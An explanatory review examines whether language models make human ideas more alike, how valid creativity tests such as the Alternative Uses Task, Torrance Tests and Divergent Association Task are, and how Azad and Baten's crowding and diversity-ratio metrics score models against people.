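Sourati and colleagues argue that language models may narrow how people reason as well as what they write. Their opinion article draws on other people's experiments, and some steps of its argument have much better support than others.

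Sourati and colleagues begin with the fact that people reason differently. For example, Native American Menominee children often group animals by habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological category. They add that groups whose members reason differently outperform groups of the most able individuals. For this they cite work by Hong and Page, which used a mathematical model and simulated problem-solvers, so it shows that variety can help but not that it usually does in real groups.

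Experiments also support the next step in the argument, that models reason in less varied ways than people. When researchers use models to simulate a crowd of people estimating a quantity, the answers converge on one idealized estimate and lose the spread of guesses that makes a crowd's average accurate. Sourati and colleagues think that chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning step by step, narrows the range further by favouring explicit, linear arguments. They cite a test in which GPT-4o learned to sort vehicles by a rule with a few exceptions. It took four times as long to learn when it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions. The test did not measure how GPT-4o affects the thinking of people who use it.

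The argument also requires that people pick up the models' habits of reasoning, and the evidence for this is indirect. The opinion experiments show that people can adopt a model's conclusion, but someone can change their mind about fracking and still reason as they always have. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides somewhat more direct evidence. Its participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time, and interacting with it made their own judgements more biased. But a bias about faces is very different from a style of reasoning. Researchers could test the claim directly by checking whether people who read step-by-step answers for months start to use fewer analogies or intuitive shortcuts of their own.

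The final steps are extrapolation. Sourati and colleagues expect the models' habits to spread through society and back into the text that trains future models. They also expect people who don't use AI to be affected. Interviewed by Grimmett in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati describes feeling pressure to speak and think like everyone else because it would seem more credible. This is plausible, but Sourati and colleagues themselves list the long-term effects as an open question and note the lack of studies that follow people over time.

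Their comparison with older technologies also supports arguments on both sides. They argue that schools and books teach methods that people have to absorb and adapt, while a language model does the reasoning for the user. But if users never absorb the model's methods, their own reasoning may stay as varied as before, even if they practice it less.

### Do people resist becoming alike?

Some researchers expect culture to resist this kind of uniformity. In Liu Xia's article, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, compares AI with globalization. The number of languages has fallen, but new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. The article adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their words for a machine's, and that more people now avoid phrases that sound like AI.

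Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, writers moved further from the AI's initial suggestions as they kept working, and recovered much, but not all, of the diversity that the suggestions had suppressed.

But people can only avoid a similarity they notice. A writer can learn that a certain word sounds like ChatGPT and stop using it, but Ines can't avoid Carla's idea if she has never seen it. Most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't realize that the assistant had influenced them. The desire to be distinctive may therefore protect style better than ideas or opinions. The admissions essays that Moon and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since their vocabulary became more varied while their ideas became more alike.

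Some people may also notice the similarity and accept it. Dong and Yakura argue that incentives can spread homogenization even when people know it harms them collectively. In their experiment, native speakers who were first shown AI ideas got higher novelty ratings, so a writer paid by such ratings would have to give up some income to be different. Switching to another company's model wouldn't help much, because spreading users across providers did not restore the lost variety.

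Acerbi's comparison doesn't settle the question, because new subcultures don't replace a lost language. But those subcultures do show that counting only what disappears overstates the overall loss, so a long-term study should also look for new ideas that people would not have had without AI.

### An experiment lasting months

A convincing test would randomly assign people to use AI or not for several months, then compare how varied their ideas are when everyone works alone. Researchers could randomize whole classes instead of individual students, because classmates copy each other's ideas. Forty classes of 25 would provide forty diversity scores, which also avoids the problem of overlapping pairs. Comparing students from different classes would show whether the AI classes had all converged on the same ideas.

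Every student would take supervised tests without AI before the trial, during it and some months after it ended, with new objects and problems each time. The main result would be:

lasting effect = (similarity after − similarity before, AI classes) − (similarity after − similarity before, other classes)

On Liu and colleagues' figures for day 30, this is (0.39 − 0.35) − (0.33 − 0.36) = 0.07. Subtracting the control group's change matters because some objects, perhaps including a sponge, lead everyone to similar ideas with or without ChatGPT.

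A third set of classes could learn the same brainstorming strategies from a printed sheet, to separate the effect of AI from that of a shared method. The tests should also cover opinions and ways of solving problems, and the results should include the spread as well as the average. The tests should also score each student's own performance, because a class could lose ability without losing variety, or the reverse. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, distinguish abilities that may weaken through disuse from what AI adds to people's work. Even then, the result would depend on whether tests such as listing uses for a sponge measure original thinking.

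The hardest part would be keeping the control classes away from AI. Suppose 90% of students in the AI classes use it, but so do 40% of the others. If two students' ideas converge only when both use AI, convergence could affect 81% of pairs in the AI classes (0.9 × 0.9) and 16% in the others (0.4 × 0.4). The trial would then measure only about two-thirds of the true effect, and that share will shrink as students who don't use AI become harder to find.

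## Can creativity tests show that someone thinks more originally?

Creativity tests can show that a group of people gave more original answers under certain conditions, but a higher score is weak evidence that any one of them has become a more original thinker. Scores on the best-known tests correlate only weakly with people's creative achievements. People also score higher when they have more time or when an examiner tells them to be creative. The tests are still useful for studying AI, mainly for comparing randomly assigned groups who take them without AI.

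### The main tests

The brick example comes from the Alternative Uses Task, in which people list as many uses as they can for a common object. Researchers score the list for fluency (the number of answers), flexibility (the number of categories) and originality (how uncommon the answers are). Some also score elaboration (the amount of detail). Someone who writes "doorstop, bookend, paperweight, red pigment" gets 4 for fluency. A scorer who groups the first three answers together as weights would give 2 for flexibility and, if only the pigment is rare, 1 for originality.

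Paul Torrance and colleagues first published the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking in 1966. The tests have a verbal form and a figural form, which is based on drawing. In *The Factor Structure of the Figural Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues describe the figural form's three ten-minute activities. People build a picture around a kidney or teardrop shape, finish and label incomplete figures, and turn rows of circles or lines into drawings. Scorers now rate fluency, originality, elaboration, how far the titles go beyond labelling the picture, and "resistance to premature closure", which means staying open to more information before settling on an answer.

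The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking with three-word puzzles like those Kumar and colleagues used. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", where the answer is "cheese". The score is the number of correct answers.

The ten-word test that Doshi and Hauser gave their writers is the Divergent Association Task, or DAT, which asks for nouns as different from each other as possible. A program turns the words into embeddings and calculates:

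DAT score = 100 × (sum of 1 − cos(u, v) over all pairs of words) ÷ (number of pairs)

Usually only the first seven valid nouns count, which makes 21 pairs. The score is the mean pairwise distance described earlier, multiplied by 100, but here the distances are between the words in one person's list instead of between different people's answers. People averaged 78.4 in Schapiro and colleagues' comparison.

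Researchers can also use the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts judge something a person has made, such as a poem or a collage. In ASCD's *Why You Shouldn't Trust Creativity Tests* (1993), the psychologist John Baer recommends that the same judges rate every piece without knowing who made it, and that each person submit more than one piece. The judges need not be famous poets, because teachers' ratings of students' work differ very little from poets' ratings. *Relationships among creativity indices* describes the method as time-consuming but valid.

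Achievement questionnaires cover what people have already done. On the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, people report accomplishments in fields such as visual art, music and science, for example having sold a piece of art. Researchers often use it to check whether other tests predict creative achievement. However, Yörük and Sen found in *A Reliability Generalization Meta-Analysis of the Creative Achievement Questionnaire* that its average reliability was 0.765, where 1 would mean that its items agree perfectly. Reliability also varied widely between studies.

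### Do high scorers do more creative work?

In *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (2011), Baer argues that researchers and schools should stop using the Torrance Tests as measures of creativity. Baer quotes two reviewers who reached similar conclusions. Wallach wrote in 1976 that tests of how many ideas people produce capture "little if any" of the systematic variation in adult creative achievement. Simonton wrote in 2007 that the correlations with creative behaviour "tend to be relatively modest".

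Baer's own evidence includes a study of 50 eighth-graders who listed unusual uses and also produced creative work for experts to judge. Scores on the list correlated 0.34 with the creativity of the students' stories, 0.19 with their mathematical word problems, 0.09 with their equations and 0.08 with their poems. With 50 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so only the result for stories was significant. Baer admits that the study was small, but Han also found, in a study of 109 children, that divergent-thinking scores predicted none of three kinds of creative work.

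Baer thinks the tests fail because there is no general creative ability for them to measure. When people write poems, stories and equations, experts' ratings of one kind of work barely predict their ratings of the others. Even the verbal and figural forms of Torrance's own test correlated at only 0.06. *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* reports 18 correlations between a divergent-thinking test and a test of creative problem-solving, of which 16 were not significant and the other two were below 0.2. If Baer is right, an AI assistant that taught people to find better uses for bricks might not improve their poetry.

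Larger reviews find a weak connection. According to Schapiro and colleagues, Kim's 2008 meta-analysis put the correlation between divergent-thinking scores and creative achievement at 0.22. *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, the update by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, put it at about 0.17. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for 4.8% and 2.9% of the variance in creative achievement.

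Intelligence might explain some of this correlation, since intelligent people could do well both on the tests and in their careers. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 112 studies with 34,610 people and found a correlation of 0.25 between the two abilities. In Kim's data, IQ correlated 0.17 with creative achievement. Given these figures, holding intelligence constant lowers the correlation between divergent thinking and achievement only from 0.22 to about 0.19. The tests therefore seem to measure something that IQ tests don't, though not much of it.

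Defenders have one much more impressive result, from Jonathan Plucker's 1999 reanalysis of data on people who took Torrance's tests as schoolchildren in the late 1950s and reported their achievements as adults. Test scores explained just under half of the variance in creative achievement (a correlation of about 0.7), more than three times as much as IQ did.

Measurement error explains part of the gap between 0.7 and 0.22. Plucker's statistical model removed it to estimate how strongly the underlying traits were related, while a plain correlation includes it. But if the test has a reliability of 0.8 and the questionnaire 0.765, removing the error raises 0.22 only to 0.28 (0.22 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.765)), so most of the gap must have other causes.

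Baer distrusts the outcome measure because Torrance's former pupils listed their own accomplishments and aspirations, and many items on the tests also involve making lists. Anyone who is happy to tell an examiner a lot would do well on both. Plucker found that only the verbal tests were powerful predictors, and suggested that the adult checklists might favour achievements that require skill with language. Baer also describes a study in which fourth-graders' opinions of their own creativity did not match experts' judgments of what the children made.

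The same problem affects the meta-analyses. Nearly all of the 70 studies in Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues' update measured achievement with questionnaires or checklists. In 58 of them, people took the test and reported their achievements at about the same time, so they show little about how well a score forecasts later outcomes. Someone who has spent ten years writing advertisements, for instance, may have become good at listing ideas because of the job.

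Other defenders accept the weak correlations but say critics expect too much. Runco and Acar argued in 2012 that divergent-thinking tests are reasonable indicators of creative potential, although potential doesn't guarantee achievement. Publishing a novel also takes training, time, money and luck, so even a perfect test of potential couldn't reliably predict who will do it. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) takes a similar position. It cites a 2015 meta-analysis in which divergent thinking correlated 0.27 with measures related to creativity, more strongly than other individual differences did.

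This defence is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test. If a high scorer never creates anything, defenders can always say that the person had the potential. A few large studies comparing test scores with expert ratings of real work in several fields, as Baer proposes, would settle more.

The case for the DAT is even more indirect. Olson and colleagues, who developed it, supported it partly by showing that people with high scores also did well on the Alternative Uses Task. *S-DAT* (2025) lists correlations of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.13 between DAT scores and originality on that task in three of their studies. But if the DAT correlates 0.32 with the Alternative Uses Task, and that task correlates 0.22 with achievement, the DAT's correlation with achievement could mathematically be anything from −0.85 to 0.99, so researchers have to measure it directly.

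### What a correlation of 0.2 is good for

Suppose a school admits the tenth of applicants with the highest scores on a creativity test, hoping to find those who will achieve the most creatively. If the correlation between test scores and creative achievement is 0.22 and both follow a bell curve, about 18 of every 100 pupils admitted will end up in the top tenth of applicants for creative achievement. Random selection would find about 10, so the test does better than chance, but most places still go to pupils outside the top tenth.

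If Ines scores higher than Boris, the chance that she also achieves more is about 57%, or 55% with the lower correlation of 0.17. A school or employer shouldn't use that difference in scores to make important decisions about either of them.

Although creativity test scores predict little about any one person's creative achievement, they can predict differences between groups because individual prediction errors average out. If researchers split a large sample at the median test score, the top half will average about 0.35 standard deviations more creative achievement than the bottom half. A study with a few hundred people could detect this difference.

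However, a correlation across people does not show whether anything else improves when one person's score goes up. Children with large vocabularies tend to read well, but memorizing the fifty words on a vocabulary test won't make a child a better reader. An AI tutor could raise people's scores on the Alternative Uses Task by teaching them a trick that works only for lists of uses. Neither Kim's correlation nor Plucker's shows whether such a gain would carry over to anything else.

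### Longer lists, more time and other ways to score higher

The best-known fault of divergent-thinking tests is that people who give more answers usually get higher originality scores. Suppose one idea in ten is rare enough to earn a point. Someone who lists four ideas earns 0.4 points on average, and someone who lists twelve earns 1.2, even though their ideas are equally original. *MuseScorer* (2025), which presents an automated way to score originality, warns that this confounds scores unless researchers adjust for the number of ideas.

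Liu and colleagues' month-long study has this problem because its novelty score was a sum over all of a student's ideas. The ChatGPT group's large lead on days 2 to 6 may therefore come partly from listing more ideas.

Dividing by the number of ideas only partly solves the problem, because people tend to write down common ideas first and find unusual ones later. Someone who stops after one clever answer can score higher than someone who lists eleven ordinary uses and the same clever one. Another option is to score only each person's best two ideas, though people with long lists still have more to choose from.

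Fluency may also matter in its own right. *Creativity in the Advertisement Domain* found that advertising professionals' creative achievement correlated 0.35 with the number of ideas they gave and almost exactly zero with the originality of those ideas. For that job, a researcher who adjusts for fluency may remove the useful part of the score. Reporting fluency and originality separately is better than combining them.

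Testing conditions affect scores even more. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) compared short time limits with longer ones or none, and found that people with more time scored 0.89 standard deviations higher for originality. Explicit instructions to be creative raised originality by 0.83 standard deviations, although publication bias may have inflated that figure. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on fluency, but the estimate for extra time was large (1.02) and very imprecise, so that effect could well be real.

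These effects are about three times the average benefit of AI to individual creativity in Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis (0.27). A small difference in how researchers treat two groups could therefore look like an effect of AI. For example, an assistant that saves people typing gives them more time to think, and one that opens with "Let's find something really unusual!" gives them an instruction that the control group never received. A fair control group would have the same thinking time and a printed card with the same sentence.

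The scoring method can also change whether a creativity test appears to predict creative achievement. In *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, people took a short version of the Torrance Tests. When their answers were scored by the test manual's rules, the correlation with creative achievement was 0.15, which was not significant. When judges rated the same answers with the Consensual Assessment Technique, it was 0.32. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this doesn't prove that judges' ratings are better.

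Researchers also disagree about how many abilities the Torrance Tests measure. Said-Metwaly and colleagues combined 33 samples of the figural form, with 6,982 people, and compared four explanations of how the five scores vary together. A single creativity factor fitted the data worst. Two factors fitted best, with fluency and originality on one, and elaboration, abstract titles and resistance to premature closure on the other. Fluency and originality would be expected to group together if longer lists earn more originality points.

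Schools often use a single total score, although Torrance advised against it. In an evaluation of AI, a total could hide a drop in originality. Language models readily add detail, so an assistant might raise people's elaboration scores enough to offset lower originality scores.

### When people take the test with AI

All of this evidence comes from people working alone. The newest studies in the update by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues are from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. If Ines takes the Alternative Uses Task with an AI assistant, her score reflects her own ideas, the assistant's ideas, her questions to it and her choice among its answers. We can't infer what that score predicts from a correlation between unaided scores and achievement.

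Ines's score probably predicts less about her when an assistant helps with the answers. Suppose real differences between people on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 5. Variances add, so real differences make up 100 ÷ (100 + 25), or 80%, of the variance in scores. If an assistant supplies half of everyone's answers, all equally good, the real differences shrink to a standard deviation of 5. If the error stays the same, they then make up only 25 ÷ (25 + 25), or 50%, of the variance. The test now measures differences between people less reliably, even if the average score has risen.

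Something like this happened in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where GPT-4's ideas helped writers with low DAT scores do as well as the high scorers. A publisher who saw only the assisted stories could not have told the two groups apart. Their use of the DAT avoids this problem because they tested people first and used the scores only to compare groups.

Average originality scores based on rarity can also rise while answers become more alike. Suppose that before ChatGPT, one person in 100 thought of grinding a brick into red pigment, and the scoring guide gives points for any answer that was that rare. If 40 people in 100 now give that answer because an assistant suggested it, all 40 get the points. Researchers who scored the answers against each other would find that pigment had become one of the most common ideas.

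An assisted test could still be a good test of how well someone works with AI. A design firm whose employees all use ChatGPT might care more about that than about what an applicant can do alone. But the firm couldn't rely on the past sixty years of studies, which tested people working without AI. It would have to validate the test for this purpose, for instance by comparing applicants' assisted scores with expert ratings of the products they later designed with AI.

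### When a model takes the test

Researchers have also given these tests to models by themselves and used the results to claim that models are more or less creative than people. On the DAT, the models in Schapiro and colleagues' comparison averaged 81.1, slightly above the human average of 78.4. A simple program that chose words by the distances between their embeddings scored 94.1. Nobody would call the program creative, so a high score doesn't show that a model is creative either.

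Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared the models with an even simpler program, which draws nouns at random from a dictionary database. When they replaced the DAT's usual embeddings, which can overrate lists of rare words, with a more recent kind, no model family scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. Most families also scored higher when told to maximize their DAT score than when given the ordinary instructions.

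This problem matters less when testing people than when testing models. A person can't easily pick nouns at random from a whole dictionary, and has to search memory for words that are far apart in meaning. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard creativity tests are hard for people partly because they tax working memory, which limits language models much less. The test questions, and sometimes the answers, are also often in the models' training data.

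Nakajima and colleagues mainly object that the DAT rewards novelty and ignores whether the words suit any purpose. They call their evaluation "human-based" because it follows psychologists' definition of creativity as novelty plus appropriateness, although a program does the scoring. In their Conditional DAT, the ten nouns must be different from each other but related to a cue. For the cue "unity", one model's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random words now fail because they are unrelated to the cue. Smaller models often did best, while more advanced ones chose more appropriate but less varied words.

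A test can match the definition of creativity and still fail to predict creative work, so Schapiro and colleagues compared 55 models' scores on four tests with the models' results on seven benchmarks. The tests were the DAT, the Conditional DAT, the Remote Associates Test and PACE, which uses word-association chains. The benchmarks covered creative writing, variety on open-ended questions, combining unrelated concepts, and scientific ideas.

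A more capable model might do better on every test, so they calculated each correlation with and without adjusting for general ability. To adjust, they predicted each model's benchmark result from its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, subtracted the prediction from the actual result, and correlated the creativity test with the difference. The table gives the results for the DAT.

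| Benchmark | Plain correlation | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, judged by users | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Creative writing, judged by a language model | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Stories with required elements, judged by several models | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Variety of repeated answers (*Artificial Hivemind* questions) | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Variety and quality of repeated answers (NoveltyBench) | 0.06 | 0.08 |

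The DAT predicted creative writing well, and it was the only test whose correlations with all three writing benchmarks were significant both before and after adjusting for general ability. The Remote Associates Test's correlations fell from between 0.44 and 0.62 to between 0.08 and 0.28 after the adjustment, so it seems to have measured mostly how capable a model was. Only PACE correlated significantly with scientific ideas (0.44), and that correlation also lost significance after the adjustment. This part of the analysis included only 20 to 22 models, so it could have missed a weak connection between the tests and scientific ideas.

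Language models judged two of the three writing benchmarks, so the DAT may succeed partly by predicting which writing those models rate highly. Its correlation was lowest for the benchmark that human users judged. But that benchmark is also the most closely tied to general ability, so the type of judge may not explain the difference.

None of the four tests significantly predicted variety across repeated answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score, yet "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its lists. The words within each list were very different, but the lists were much alike. If two people each asked GPT-5.4 for one list, both would get "quasar" about 95% of the time.

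Schapiro and colleagues also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. A developer who looked only at the DAT would conclude that the training had made the models more creative. The drop in the number of different words matters more for homogenization, and the DAT doesn't measure it. At best, the DAT gives a quick first estimate of how well a model writes stories.

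### Comparing groups who work without AI

The tests give stronger evidence when researchers randomly assign people to use AI or not, and later test everyone without it. Random assignment spreads talkative, intelligent and practiced list-makers evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences. Everyone takes the same test under the same conditions, so a generous time limit raises both groups' averages. The researchers also don't need an accurate score for each person, because they are comparing averages. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is only 0.1 standard deviations.

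A larger sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. If an assistant taught all 200 people in the AI group to write longer lists, their total originality scores would rise even if none of their ideas were better. Researchers can guard against this by reporting fluency separately, scoring each person's best ideas, and having judges rate the answers without knowing which group they came from. They should also choose the main score in advance. With five Torrance scores, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 23% if the scores were independent. Sio and colleagues, who pooled 844 effects from 169 studies of creativity training, say that earlier meta-analyses overlooked how strongly publication bias may have affected their results.

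Baer's advice for schools also applies here. If we know what kind of creativity we care about, we can have people do that kind of work and judge the result. To find out whether an assistant makes students better at writing stories, researchers could have each student write two stories alone after the trial and have five qualified judges rate them all. With 400 students, that means 4,000 ratings, which is expensive, but any difference between the groups would then be in how well they write stories rather than how well they list uses for a brick.

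Such a result would support a fairly narrow claim, for example that students who had used the assistant for a term wrote more original stories on their own. To claim that it made them more original thinkers in general, researchers would need to find similar gains in several unrelated kinds of work, because skill at one often doesn't carry over to another. Baer accepts that training in divergent thinking leads students to produce more creative stories, poems and collages, and attributes this to the variety of tasks in most courses. An assistant that people use for many kinds of work might have similarly broad effects, but a test that only involves listing uses for a brick couldn't detect them.

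## Can a model be scored before people use it?

Developers can score a model before anyone uses it, but the existing scores measure the model's own answers and behaviour, not how varied people's ideas are after using it. One kind of test draws many answers from the model and checks whether they overlap more than unaided people's answers do. In another, one language model plays the user and a second judges how the assistant behaved. Both cost far less than a trial with hundreds of people, so a developer can run them on every new version of an assistant.

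### Comparing the model's overlap with people's

Azad and Baten start with a task, such as writing a slogan for a new smartphone, and an overlap measure that gives any two answers a score between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same). The average score over pairs of unaided people's answers is the human crowding. The average over pairs of the model's answers is the model crowding. Two figures then compare the model with people:

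Δ (excess crowding) = model crowding − human crowding, or 0 if the result is negative

ρ (human-relative diversity ratio) = (1 − model crowding) ÷ (1 − human crowding)

If people's answers overlap by 0.2 on average and the model's by 0.6, then Δ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and ρ is (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The model's answers are therefore half as diverse as people's. When ρ is 1 or more, Δ is 0 and the model is at parity. The same model would be at parity on a task where people's answers also overlapped by 0.6.

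In the slogan task, Azad and Baten report crowding of 0.596 for people and 0.926 for GPT-5.4, with a Δ of 0.331. The ρ of 0.179 means that GPT-5.4's slogans were less than a fifth as diverse as people's.

### The cost of using the same model as others

Azad and Baten also estimate how much a user loses when X other people use the same model for the same task. Each additional user is another chance of an overlap that wouldn't have happened without the model. They put the chance of at least one such overlap at 1 − exp(−XΔ), and multiply it by γ, the value of having a distinctive product:

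cost of redundancy = γ × (1 − exp(−XΔ))

Suppose a distinctive slogan is worth £1,000 to a copywriter (γ = £1,000). Using GPT-5.4 loses the copywriter £282 of that value if one other person uses it too, £809 if five others do, and £964 if ten do. The copywriter should use GPT-5.4 only if its other benefits, such as a catchier slogan or time saved, are worth more than the loss. Someone who needs a line for a birthday card probably doesn't care whether strangers have used it, so γ and the loss are both close to zero.

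The copywriter may not know how many rivals use GPT-5.4. If there are N people in the market and each of the others uses it with probability p, the expected cost is:

γ × (1 − (1 − p + p × exp(−Δ))^(N − 1))

If each of ten rivals has a 10% chance of using GPT-5.4, the expected cost of using it is £249. If each has a 50% chance, the expected cost is £781. The same model can therefore cost much more to use in one market than in another.

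### Stories, uses and slogans

Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing very short stories, listing uses for objects and writing slogans. Their human baseline was 87 stories from a Reddit forum, written for three prompts (one was about a parachute that won't open), plus the 3,047 uses for five objects and the 659 slogans described earlier. They collected the slogans by giving people three minutes to advertise a new smartphone.

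Each model gave 450 answers, one per request. These were 50 answers for every prompt and object, plus 50 slogans. The table shows the results with overlap measured by embeddings.

| Task | Model | ρ | Cost with ten other users (share of γ) | ρ with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 84% | 0.616 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.486 | 78% | 0.699 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.446 | 81% | 0.724 |
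| Uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.526 | 85% | 0.507 |
| Uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.309 | 94% | 0.739 |
| Uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.645 | 76% | 0.766 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.179 | 96% | 0.927 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.673 | 73% | 0.960 |
| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.660 | 74% | 0.926 |

Without personas, all nine combinations of model and task fell below parity, as did their entire 95% confidence intervals. No model was the most diverse on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest ρ for stories and slogans but by far the lowest for uses, so a single ranking of the three models would be misleading for some tasks.

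Fifty answers were enough to estimate a model's average overlap, because increasing the sample from 40 to 50 changed the average by about 0.1% at most.

For uses and slogans, the comparison probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Most people listed several answers, and Azad and Baten picked from anywhere in each person's list, while the models gave one answer per request. Since common ideas usually come first, a random item from someone's list is probably more unusual than that person's first answer. Comparing the models with people's first answers would be fairer.

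The way they resample the data also matters for a model close to parity. They draw 50 answers from the model's 50 with repeats allowed, so about 2% of the pairs consist of an answer and a copy of itself. People's slogans come from a much larger pool, so this happens to them less often. A model exactly as diverse as people would therefore score about 0.98 for slogans and appear to miss parity. The effect is far too small to explain a score of 0.179. (The paper is inconsistent about what it resamples for slogans. One passage names the slogans themselves, but the fuller description has Azad and Baten draw people first and then one slogan from each, which is the safer method.)

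### Temperature and personas

Azad and Baten also tested whether developers can raise ρ without retraining the model. One way is to raise the temperature. In all nine combinations, ρ was higher at the highest temperature they tried than at the lowest. The gain ranged from 0.014 for GPT-5.4's uses to 0.254 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's slogans. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten answers per prompt or object at each temperature.

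Personas usually helped more. Azad and Baten combined five personality traits into 32 profiles and told the model to answer as a person with one of those profiles. This raised ρ in eight of the nine combinations. GPT-5.4's slogans improved most, from 0.179 to 0.927, which cuts the penalty with ten other users from 96% of γ to about 26%. The exception was GPT-5.4's uses, where ρ fell slightly, within the margin of error.

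Personas would help only if a company gave different ones to different users. If everyone got the same persona, such as a cheerful extrovert, the answers might overlap as much as before. Azad and Baten didn't score the quality of the answers in either test, so some of the added variety may be worthless.

### What counts as an overlap

ρ depends heavily on how overlap is measured. For alternative uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.309 when overlap was measured with embeddings. It scored 0.715 when a language model grouped answers that expressed the same use and only answers in the same group counted as overlapping. The same change raised GPT-5.4 from 0.526 to 0.866 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.645 to 0.938. For stories, comparing one-sentence plot summaries instead of the full text raised GPT-5.4 from 0.372 to 0.509.

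The conclusion that models overlap more than people is more reliable than these figures. Every combination stayed below parity under every measure tested, and the three models kept the same order for both uses and stories. These results support using ρ to rank models on a task, but they don't support a statement such as "this model is 69% less diverse than people" unless it names the measure.

Δ, which determines the cost, also changes. For a model below parity, Δ equals (1 − ρ) × (1 − human crowding), so it can't exceed 1 − ρ. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's uses, Δ falls from 0.142 when measured with embeddings to at most 0.062 when measured with groups. The cost with ten other users therefore falls from 76% of γ to at most 46%.

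Groups also suit the cost formula better. When the measure only records whether two answers express the same idea, the average overlap is the probability that they do. An average embedding score isn't a probability, and its scale is partly arbitrary. If Azad and Baten had used the plain cosine instead of rescaling it, and had counted negative values as zero, ρ for GPT-5.4's slogans would have stayed about the same. But Δ would have roughly doubled, to 0.66, and the cost with one other user would have risen from 28% of γ to about 48%. The copywriter shouldn't take the £282 literally, because a different scale would change it even if the slogans stayed the same.

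### When thousands of people use the same model

For any model that scores even slightly below parity, the formula's penalty approaches the full value of γ as the number of other users grows. A model that scored 0.999 for slogans would have a Δ of only about 0.0004, but with 10,000 other users its penalty would be 98% of γ, while a model that scored 1 would have no penalty. No realistic sample would be large enough to distinguish these two scores, since the confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash's slogans runs from 0.562 to 0.746.

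The formula also leaves out the duplicates that large groups produce without AI. Suppose two unaided people name the same use for a brick 5% of the time, and two people with the assistant do so 10% of the time, so Δ is 0.05. If each comparison is independent, the chance that at least one of X other people matches you is 1 − 0.95^X when everyone is unaided and 1 − 0.9^X if everyone uses the assistant. The table compares the increase in this chance with the value the formula gives.

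| Other people | Cost by the formula (share of γ) | Extra chance of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 39% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Among 100 people, someone would almost certainly have had your idea without the assistant, so the assistant can hardly make a duplicate more likely. It can still increase the number of duplicates from about five to about ten. A company might well prefer five competitors with the same product to ten, in which case the cost should depend on the number of duplicates. Azad and Baten describe their formula as a convenient choice and say that their main point holds for any cost that rises with overlap and with the number of users. That is reasonable, but the formula is therefore more useful for a market of ten copywriters than for all ChatGPT users.

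A person deciding whether to use the model also needs to know how often human work resembles the model's, which neither Δ nor ρ measures. If ten rivals use GPT-5.4 and the copywriter works alone, the copywriter's risk of writing a slogan like theirs depends on that rate. Azad and Baten compare people with each other and the model with itself, but not people with the model.

### From the model's answers to people's work

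The framework's biggest limitation is that what people submit can differ from what the model writes, because they choose among suggestions, edit them and add their own details. Azad and Baten acknowledge that the interface and the user's expertise can change the result, and they recommend using their scores to decide which versions to test with people.

The story-writing experiment by Li, Hu and colleagues, described earlier, shows how large this gap can be. Dividing each arrangement's diversity figure by the figure for all-human stories gives a ratio similar to ρ. This ratio was about 0.36 for GPT-4 Turbo alone, 0.40 when people reviewed its drafts and 0.75 when people did the revising. A model-only sample would have given the same score for all three arrangements.

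People also type different things. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) notes that users have so much freedom in what they enter that it isn't obvious why two of them should get similar results. A copywriter who describes the phone's unusual hinge will get different slogans from one who types only "slogan for a new smartphone". Azad and Baten gave each model the same instructions 50 times, which is closer to many users who all type the same minimal request.

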